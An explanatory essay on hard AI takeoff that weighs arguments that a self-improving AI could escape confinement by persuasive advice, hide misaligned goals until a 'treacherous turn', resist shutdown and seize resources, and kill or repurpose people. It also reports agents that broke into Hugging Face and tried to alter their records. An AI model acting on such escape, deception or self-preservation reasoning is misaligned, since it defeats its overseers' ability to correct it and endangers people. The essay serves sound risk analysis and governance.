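# Hard takeoff and human control: would a rapidly self-improving AI use people as raw material or upload them by force?

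## What a hard takeoff is, and what is claimed about human control

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it within minutes, days or months. Some writers call it a fast takeoff, or "foom". A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Most accounts attribute the rise to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then design even better ones. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

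People who fear a hard takeoff claim that it would leave humans little control over what followed. In the worst versions, the AI takes human bodies apart for their material or copies human minds into computers without asking. These outcomes are the last steps in a long argument, and a person can accept the earlier steps without accepting these.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He began by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human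 intelligence far behind. The explosion depends on the new machines designing still better ones, a step that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes is only implicit in Good's wording.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). In that passage, he argues that the explosion would happen but gives no reason to expect the machine to be docile. He also thought that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

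Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the part that Good had stipulated. He wrote that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition is more about prediction than speed, since past that point minds greater than human drive events and people can no longer foresee where those events lead. Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap. He doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman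 machine confined, and he listed human extinction as one possible result, perhaps not the most frightening. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Later writers often use the words interchangeably, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as the hypothesized end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even to cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, or in which the gains soon die out. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of gains to speed up the next.

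*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of how weak the self-improvement loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff search the web for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google is improving itself recursively, but the effect is too small to cause an explosion. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others.

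### Three definitions of speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. "Hard takeoff" is usually used more loosely, to cover his fast category and the shorter end of his moderate one. He based the categories on what people would have time to do. In a slow takeoff, governments could respond and engineers could test each system before building a stronger one, but a fast takeoff would leave no time for either. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes Tobias Baumann's objection that the starting point is hard to identify. He expects AI to pass people in some fields long before others, so there would be no single day on which it reaches human level.

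*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes the hard takeoff predicted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with "foom", as one in which a single system pulls away from the rest and quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson spent years disputing this with him. Hanson also thought change could be fast, and that the world economy might come to double every few months, driven by whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains detailed enough to reproduce their behaviour. He denied only that one project, or a handful, would leave everyone else behind.

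Yudkowsky also said it would take "weeks or less" once self-improvement passes a critical point, a claim that *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) quotes in order to dispute. He also thought a gap could open in other ways. In his 2008 essay *Hard takeoff*, he imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many, and gains thousands of times more computing power without first becoming any smarter.

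Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses economic statistics and doesn't require deciding what "human level" means. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%; at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the economy before the strongest ones arrive.

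In a 2021 reply, however, Yudkowsky said he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no boom, and then everyone to die within seconds. Christiano's test measures how much economic warning people would get, so it would not register this extremely abrupt takeoff, in which world output never doubles in a year.

A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense can still be fast by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year, while human output is held constant for simplicity. Four years before AI output matches human output, it is only about 1% as large. World output almost doubles over those four years, then doubles again in the next year alone. Any ordinary growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts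 as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is half of human output, and the economy has grown by only about half in the preceding four years. Growth is smooth in both cases, but AI still goes from a sector too small to notice to one that outproduces all of humanity in only a few years.

### The claim in four steps

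The claim about human control depends on both Bostrom's timescale and Yudkowsky's gap, which are answers to different questions. The full claim has four steps.

1. **Self-improvement runs away quickly.** AI takes over the work of AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less, as GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* puts it. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems, and because AI can run in many copies at once, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such a thing is possible. One ground for doubt, which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* develops, is that experiments take time and no amount of intelligence removes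 the wait.

2. **The leading system becomes more powerful than everyone else before people can react.** Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world is a decisive strategic advantage. If an AI held one, people would suffer a loss of control, meaning that they could no longer correct, stop or overrule it, unless it went on accepting correction of its own accord.

3. **Its goals give people no protection.** An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such goals need not include any ill will. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, located the danger in indifference: people need scarce resources to stay alive, and an AI could put the same resources to other uses. Resources are a standard example of an instrumental goal, something worth having for almost any final goal.

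4. **The system consumes people or uploads them without consent.** Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The two outcomes are less alike than the pairing suggests. An AI that breaks people down for material treats them as matter, while an AI that uploads them must have some use for their minds. Forced uploading could even come from an AI that values human lives and gives no weight to human wishes, so the protection missing at the third step may be protection of consent alone.

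The third step is logically independent of the first two, because how fast a system improved and how strong it became do not determine its goals. In practice, speed still affects whether people can correct those goals, since a rapid takeoff leaves less time to find and fix a bad one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that automating AI research could itself weaken human oversight.

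Either of the first two steps could also hold without the other. If a dozen rival systems all improved explosively and kept pace with one another, the first step would hold and the second would fail, which is roughly Hanson's position. Conversely, Yudkowsky's AI that takes over the internet's spare computers could gain a commanding lead with very little self-improvement.

The fourth step differs from the others because it needs both the second and the third: the AI must have enough power to carry it out and goals that do not protect people. Even then, a dominant, indifferent AI might leave people alone because they were not in its way, or might kill them as a side effect without using their bodies. The fourth step also depends on whether the machinery to convert human bodies or scan human brains could exist at the required scale.

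The probability of the whole chain is therefore the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. If every step had even odds on that basis, the result would be one in sixteen. This figure only illustrates the multiplication. It is not an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which could happen without the first step or the last.

If a takeoff stayed under human control, only the first step of the chain, runaway self-improvement, would have happened. For example, a company's AI systems might do several years' worth of research in a month while the company could still inspect, halt and retrain them. This is close to the future Good had in mind, in which the machine is docile. It could still be a hard time to live through. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that societies would have to settle major questions far faster than their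 institutions were designed to. Some people could also keep control while the rest had very little say. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats it as a separate danger that a state might use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Most of humanity would then have lost its influence to other humans, which is a serious problem but a different one from losing it to an AI.

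### Which evidence can reach which step

The evidence comes in eight kinds, and most of them can speak to only part of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | Steps | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 2, 3, 4 | Whether speed alone would remove control, and whether a powerful AI would have reason to take what people need |
| Thought experiment | 3, 4 | What would follow from a given goal, though not how likely anyone is to build an AI that has it |
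| Historical analogy | 1, 2 | How quickly earlier transitions ran, and how far the leaders got ahead |
| Mathematical model | 1 | Under which assumptions self-improvement speeds up, holds steady or fades |
| Engineering estimate | 2, 4 | How long physical power and brain scanning would take to build, however clever the designer |
| Measurement | 1 | How much AI speeds up AI research at present |
| Observed behaviour of AI systems | 2, 3 | Whether existing systems pursue unintended goals or evade control |
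| Expert forecast | 1 to 4 | What informed people believe after weighing much of the same material |

People could detect the first step by measurement while it was happening. They could observe the fourth only when it was too late for that to help them, so the case for expecting it has to rest on reasoning about goals and on estimates of what physics and engineering allow.

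## The argument that speed itself removes control

The second step of the claim, that the leading system would overpower everyone else before people could react, goes back to a disagreement about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler expected superhuman machines soon and considered them a threat, but thought people could lock them up, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was impractical in principle. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

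At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the jailers' time. The prisoner has years to compose each message, and it needs the jailers to follow only one piece of advice without seeing where it leads. Vinge does not discuss how the same ratio limits the prisoner's information. If a jailer takes one minute to answer, the prisoner waits almost two years. Thinking faster gives it more time to plan each message but doesn't increase the number of exchanges, and anyone trying to manipulate people learns a lot from watching how they react. This makes the escape less certain than Vinge suggested, though jailers who want useful work from the machine have to keep talking to it.

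Vinge considered speed the lesser advantage. He called a human-equivalent mind running fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, would reach any human insight. So the prisoner's speed is dangerous only if it is already intelligent enough to understand its jailers.

### How much thought fits into a week

A factor of a million is extreme, but a much smaller one would still give the system far more time to think than the people overseeing it. At 100 times human speed, it would do 700 days of thinking in a week. If a company's managers see a worrying test result on Monday and agree on a response the following Monday, the system has had the equivalent of nearly two years to prepare. A three-month public inquiry would give it 25 years.

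A developer can also run many copies of an AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper puts OpenAI's capacity at around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and divides this by 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day. Models produced about that many tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones.

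On the middle figure, the copies would do about 380,000 years of one researcher's work in a week. But running more copies and running each copy faster draw on the same computing power. The budget that runs 20 million copies at a human pace runs 200,000 at 100 times that pace, provided the hardware can produce each copy's output fast enough.

A total of 380,000 years of work split among many copies of an AI is also not equivalent to 380,000 years of continuous thought by one. Copies would help a great deal with searching a million programs for security flaws, but much less with a proof in which every line depends on the line before. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts and that some valuable research is hard to divide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the number of copies an inadequate measure of capability,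 because the copies also need tools, permissions and local information, may coordinate badly, and may share a weakness.

### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

Extra thinking removes human control only if the system can turn it into power over everyone who might oppose it. Bostrom argues that it could, by comparing the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, reports that in his historical examples the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the lead is three months and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes almost three months before the second project starts. If the takeoff instead lasts ten years, both projects are in takeoff at the same time for nearly all of it.

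Even a rival that has started its own takeoff can end up far behind if progress accelerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's capability first doubles in four months and that every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower runs the same course one month late. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the follower has nearly finished its own. Shortly before the end of the eighth month, the leader has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level, while the follower has yet to complete its third doubling. The one-month delay never changed. (Bostrom's reasons for expecting acceleration rest on a growth equation, which belongs with the other mathematical models.)

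Bostrom also thought an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a "singleton", a single agency that makes the world's decisions. A reader commenting on KatjaGrace's guide attributes part of this difference to risk aversion. A government offered even odds of world dominance or destruction would probably decline, but an AI without that caution might accept. Governments could try to prevent this by monitoring or seizing the leading project, but Bostrom expected small, secret projects to be hard to trace.

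Paul Christiano, writing in the same guide, thought most of this unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself, and the rest of the world then does further research faster than the group can. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. He added in the discussion that even then it would have only a modest fraction of world output.

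Another commenter replied that an AI wouldn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could aim to overpower the world's armies or steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano answered that theft on that scale requires the AI to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that governments would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets than fall victim to the firm. But he agreed that a very fast rise in capability would probably bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

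Christiano's number is out of date. His team starts with $1 billion and needs a ten-thousandfold gain to reach $10 trillion, but a team that starts with $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But projects that large are much easier for governments to find.

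The jump itself remains in dispute. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies the fast takeoff as Bostrom's major argument for a decisive advantage and then argues against it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that developers would exploit Bostrom's sources of sudden gain, such as having a new AI read the whole internet or buying cheap extra hardware, long before AI reached human level. The objection has held up well at least for reading the internet, because developers have trained their models on internet text for years.

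A leader might win even without a sudden jump in capability. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Three months would then hold as much change as 2.5 to 25 years of the Industrial Revolution, so a short lead could matter a great deal. But the review concedes that a key argument in the original essay was flawed, and the comparison assumes that followers don't get quicker at copying as everything else speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A takeoff lasting days would fit well within that gap, but one lasting three years would not, unless the leader could stop its methods from spreading.

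### Why there might be only one attempt

According to CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, the key advantage of a slow takeoff is the chance to correct safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful. Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn" gives a reason to doubt that weaker systems would reveal what needs correcting.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a hypothetical scenario. For years, smarter software makes cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". An AI with unintended goals has reason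 to cooperate while its makers can switch it off or change it, and that reason disappears once they can't. *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak agent may also cooperate because it gains more from trade than from force.

The AI need not have been lying all along. Bostrom imagines one whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to be useful and pleasant. Later the AI becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A search for hidden plans during the early tests would have found none. In another of his variants, an AI malfunctions in a way that teaches its makers a false lesson, then lets them shut it down so that they will trust a successor with similar goals more.

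If the AI turns against people once it holds a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it fails. Engineers normally make a new technology safe by finding mistakes, correcting them and trying again, but in this case they couldn't try again.

If good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, it is hard to see how any observed behaviour could count against this idea. But good behaviour is some evidence if a misaligned system sometimes fails to hide its goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would pass every test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would give itself away in one test out of five, passing ten independent tests brings the chance down to about 1%. Testing is therefore more informative the more often a dishonest system slips, and Bostrom's worry is that a much cleverer system slips less. Real tests of a single system also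 aren't independent, since a system that can recognise one test may recognise them all.

The treacherous turn also requires the AI to judge its own strength correctly. An AI that overestimated itself would strike too early and fail, leaving people with a warning and a case to study. The speed of takeoff matters most to the treacherous turn because it affects the chance of such a failure. Developers might build many systems strong enough to try but too weak to succeed if takeoff lasted ten years, and none if it lasted ten days.

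### What a 2026 group of researchers expects

Chan and colleagues raise some of the same worries about the automation of AI research, without assuming that any AI would seize power in this way. They calculate that, if current estimates of research returns held and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. This is far slower than the takeoff in days that Bostrom thought possible, but still faster than most legislatures pass laws.

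They expect dangers such as biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control to arrive sooner, and defences to speed up unevenly. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

Their second worry is that people who no longer do the research lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system might then corrupt the development of its successors. To illustrate AI acting outside its bounds, they describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation during a security evaluation, coordinated with one another and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident counts against the assumption that many copies will stay separate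 because their operators told them to. It does not show a treacherous turn, since the agents had no decisive advantage and people caught them.

The third concern is about people as much as machines. Courts, rival states and company boards can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A government that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power, and a state might attack first to stop a rival from gaining a decisive military lead. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes this pressure in a case where the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both sides believe the lead will be decisive, China has a reason to consider strikes on American data centres before the United States gets there, so belief in the speed argument could cause a war even if the argument were wrong.

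### Delays that thought cannot remove

An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people still has to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive and voters to go to the polls. Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, with 50 spent thinking and 50 spent waiting for experiments. Speeding up the thinking a hundredfold cuts the total to 50.5 weeks, so the project runs just under twice as fast. If experiments took only 10 of the 100 weeks, it would run about nine times as fast.

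Chan and colleagues accept that delays from experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even generally superhuman AI from greatly accelerating technological progress. Training the largest models can also take three months or more. These delays give people fixed points at which to inspect a system before it becomes more powerful.

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that the waits also slow human responses, and that an AI might avoid many of them. It could plan during the delay, choose experiments more carefully and run more of them in parallel. It would not need a new factory to persuade officials or break into computers. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. The reply is strongest for digital attacks and weakest for anything that requires the AI to replace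 the people who run power stations and supply chains. A later section covers the engineering question of how quickly machines could build that replacement.

People could also get help from fast AIs. In a 2007 talk, which a commenter transcribed under KatjaGrace's guide, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro said that humans probably couldn't monitor much faster AIs, but other AIs could. He imagined many AI systems and people living under a kind of constitution, with each having an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. Applied to Vinge's story, a monitor that thought as fast as the prisoner would remove the prisoner's time advantage.

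Omohundro's arrangement works only if the monitors are reliable and don't fail together. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem and say recent systems have become harder to oversee. They think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, though a defender's organisation may still take days to approve a fix that software wrote in seconds. They also allow for better outcomes than the speed argument suggests. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society time to respond, and it might speed up safety research.

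### Losing control without a sudden jump

Everything so far has treated rapid change as the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a smooth rise could also outrun safeguards. They define a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, constrain and interrupt AI systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens, even without a sudden jump in either.

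This could happen at a steady pace. Suppose developers release a significant change every three months, and reviewers need six months to assess each one. If the reviewers work on one change at a time, they will have assessed four of eight changes after two years, and the backlog will keep growing. If they can assess changes in parallel, the backlog stays at about two. If developers hold back each change until its review is complete, no unassessed systems are in use, however fast the research goes. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves note that a slow response does not prove that safeguards have failed, because developers can delay deployment or existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

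They also acknowledge that the gap is a concept, not a measurement. Nobody has put capability and control on a common scale, so the equation cannot show that the gap is actually growing. A gap may also widen and still leave an ample margin of safety, or stay constant and already be dangerous. To have control, a person named as overseer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Speed removes the time, but an overseer can lack good information or authority at any speed. Their argument therefore weakens the claim that a slow takeoff would be safe, but gives little support to the claim that a fast one must be fatal.

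### Deciding before it starts

If institutions are too slow to deliberate during an intelligence explosion, they can still make some decisions beforehand. Chan and colleagues base their proposals on this idea, and want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how quickly it is progressing and how people oversee it. Outside evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

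Other measures would control the pace of development directly. Governments could set safety conditions for continued development, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres, and require some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. The authors also propose emergency plans, stronger medical defences and international agreements that other countries could verify. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

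Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Vinge rejected plans of this kind in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, since competitors would prefer a more capable version without them. Verification is the best answer to him so far, because a country has much less reason to race if it can check that its rivals have slowed down too. But verification would have to detect small secret projects as well as large ones, and the tools would have to be ready before the takeoff began.

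## The argument that people would be treated as raw material

The idea of people as raw material comes mostly from one sentence by Yudkowsky. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, he wrote that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence follows a story in which an AI thinks a million times as fast as people, works out how to design proteins, and uses them to develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) within about a week. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Unless it took account of the effect on living things, this would kill everyone, even if it never singled people out. Without that context, the sentence sounds like a prediction that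 machines will mine human bodies.

Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms in a list of questions for the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, leaving you alive is an opportunity cost for an AI that could make paperclips out of you. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found much of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

The argument is that an AI can be highly intelligent without having good goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people use some of those resources. An AI whose goal gives people no weight would therefore have a reason to take what they live on and no reason to hold back.

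### Why intelligence would not bring kindness

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

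Bostrom argues, against many people's first response, that a highly intelligent machine might not see that killing everyone is wrong, even if moral facts exist and grasping them moves people to act. The machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

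The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't show how easy it would be to build any particular goal into a machine. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, which begins from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version establishes how likely the first superintelligence is to be indifferent to people. To address that question, Bostrom adds a separate claim that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to give a machine than anything resembling human values. This was a reasonable guess about machines whose goals a programmer writes down, but it is much less obviously true of systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

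### Why almost any goal calls for more resources

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being switched off, he said in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), because it couldn't win games while it was off. It would also play better with more computing power, and his later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would protect it against the loss of any one machine.

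Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom thought the word misleading, because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He compared them to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but people with very different aims all file, because not filing would get in the way. His general claim, which he called "instrumental convergence", is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The goals he listed are survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

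Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs metal, energy, factories and computers to plan with, and it can always use more of these to make more paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but they use land and power that could go into paperclips, and they might try to stop it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

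Asking for fewer paperclips may not solve the problem. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32. After making them, it can count them again, test whether they meet the specification, and build better instruments to repeat the test. Each check makes it very slightly more certain that it has succeeded, so if it has nothing better to do, it keeps gathering resources for more checks. Bostrom assumes here that the AI gives up nothing it cares about by using resources. If it gave up even a little with each check, it would eventually stop, so a designer who could reliably make the AI averse to using resources would have solved this version of the problem.

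Bostrom also grants that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily collect and convert them, or that faces rivals of similar strength. His argument best fits an AI with mature technology and no serious opposition, one that has already gained the decisive advantage described earlier.

### How much material there is in people

People would be a poor source of raw material. All eight billion human bodies together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg and would fit into a cube about 740 metres on a side. The Earth's crust weighs about 3 × 10²² kg, or about 75 billion kilograms for each kilogram of human body.

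Human bodies would be an especially poor source of iron for a paperclip maker. An adult's body contains around four grams, enough for perhaps four small paperclips, and the iron in all of humanity weighs less than the steel the world produces in ten minutes. People would also be a poor fuel. At roughly 10 million joules per kilogram, burning every human body would release about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, or a little over two days of the world's present energy use.

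An AI that had already taken control might collect this material, though no AI would overthrow humanity just to get it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yields more resources than collecting it uses.

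Even so, the AI would gain little energy by Soares's own figure. He recalled, while warning that he had not checked it for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, burning every living thing on Earth would give the AI a one-time gain equal to about ten days of the planet's sunlight. He thinks this could still be worth having, because starting slightly earlier would let its probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

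### Dying as a side effect

An AI could also kill everyone without using their atoms. Soares's main example is a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures its light for power. The Earth would freeze if the AI built one without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it.

Waste heat would do similar damage with much less construction. Civilisation now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 8,700 times as much. After 13 doublings, energy use would be about 8,200 times today's, and machines on Earth would give off nearly as much heat as arrives from the Sun.

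People would be in trouble well before that. After ten doublings, machines would add about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts to the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth would have to radiate the extra heat into space, and the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. So 17% more heat would raise the Earth's temperature by about 4%, or roughly 11 °C, before counting feedbacks such as additional water vapour. After 13 doublings, the same calculation gives a rise of nearly 70 °C.

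If energy use doubles every 30 years, ten doublings take three centuries. If it doubled every three months, in line with the pace Hanson thought possible for a whole economy, those ten doublings would take two and a half years.

The calculation covers only heat that would not otherwise have reached the Earth, such as heat from fusion reactors or from orbiting power stations that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, although enough of them would leave no room for farms. An AI could move its hottest industries into space, and it might have to, because computers need cooling too. But it would then keep the Earth at a temperature that suited its machines, which might not suit crops. Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Soares's post in a comment on it, thought industry wrecking the climate was both more plausible and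 more important than a Dyson sphere.

Soares also gives a reason unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for an AI to get rid of people than to secure everything it owns against whatever they build next. Another commenter objected that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to every human being, and that this would not take much energy compared with keeping that person alive. If so, the risk of a rival would be a motive mainly for an AI that had only just taken over and was still fairly weak.

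### Could people pay for their keep?

A superintelligence might be better than people at everything and still gain from trading with them. This follows from the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* explains with two invented countries. Freedonia, which is faster at making both goods, needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and makes everything itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania 45 instead of 50.

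Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it protects anyone. The principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. A stronger party may also be able to take the land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, while the land and sunlight that support the person would be worth $1,000 a day to it in some other use. Compared with ignoring the person, the AI would gain $20 a day by trading and $1,000 a day by taking the land.

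He uses horses as an example of what can happen to workers in that position. When cars arrived, many horses could still do useful work, but it was worth less than the cost of their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses the same case with little reference to AI. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

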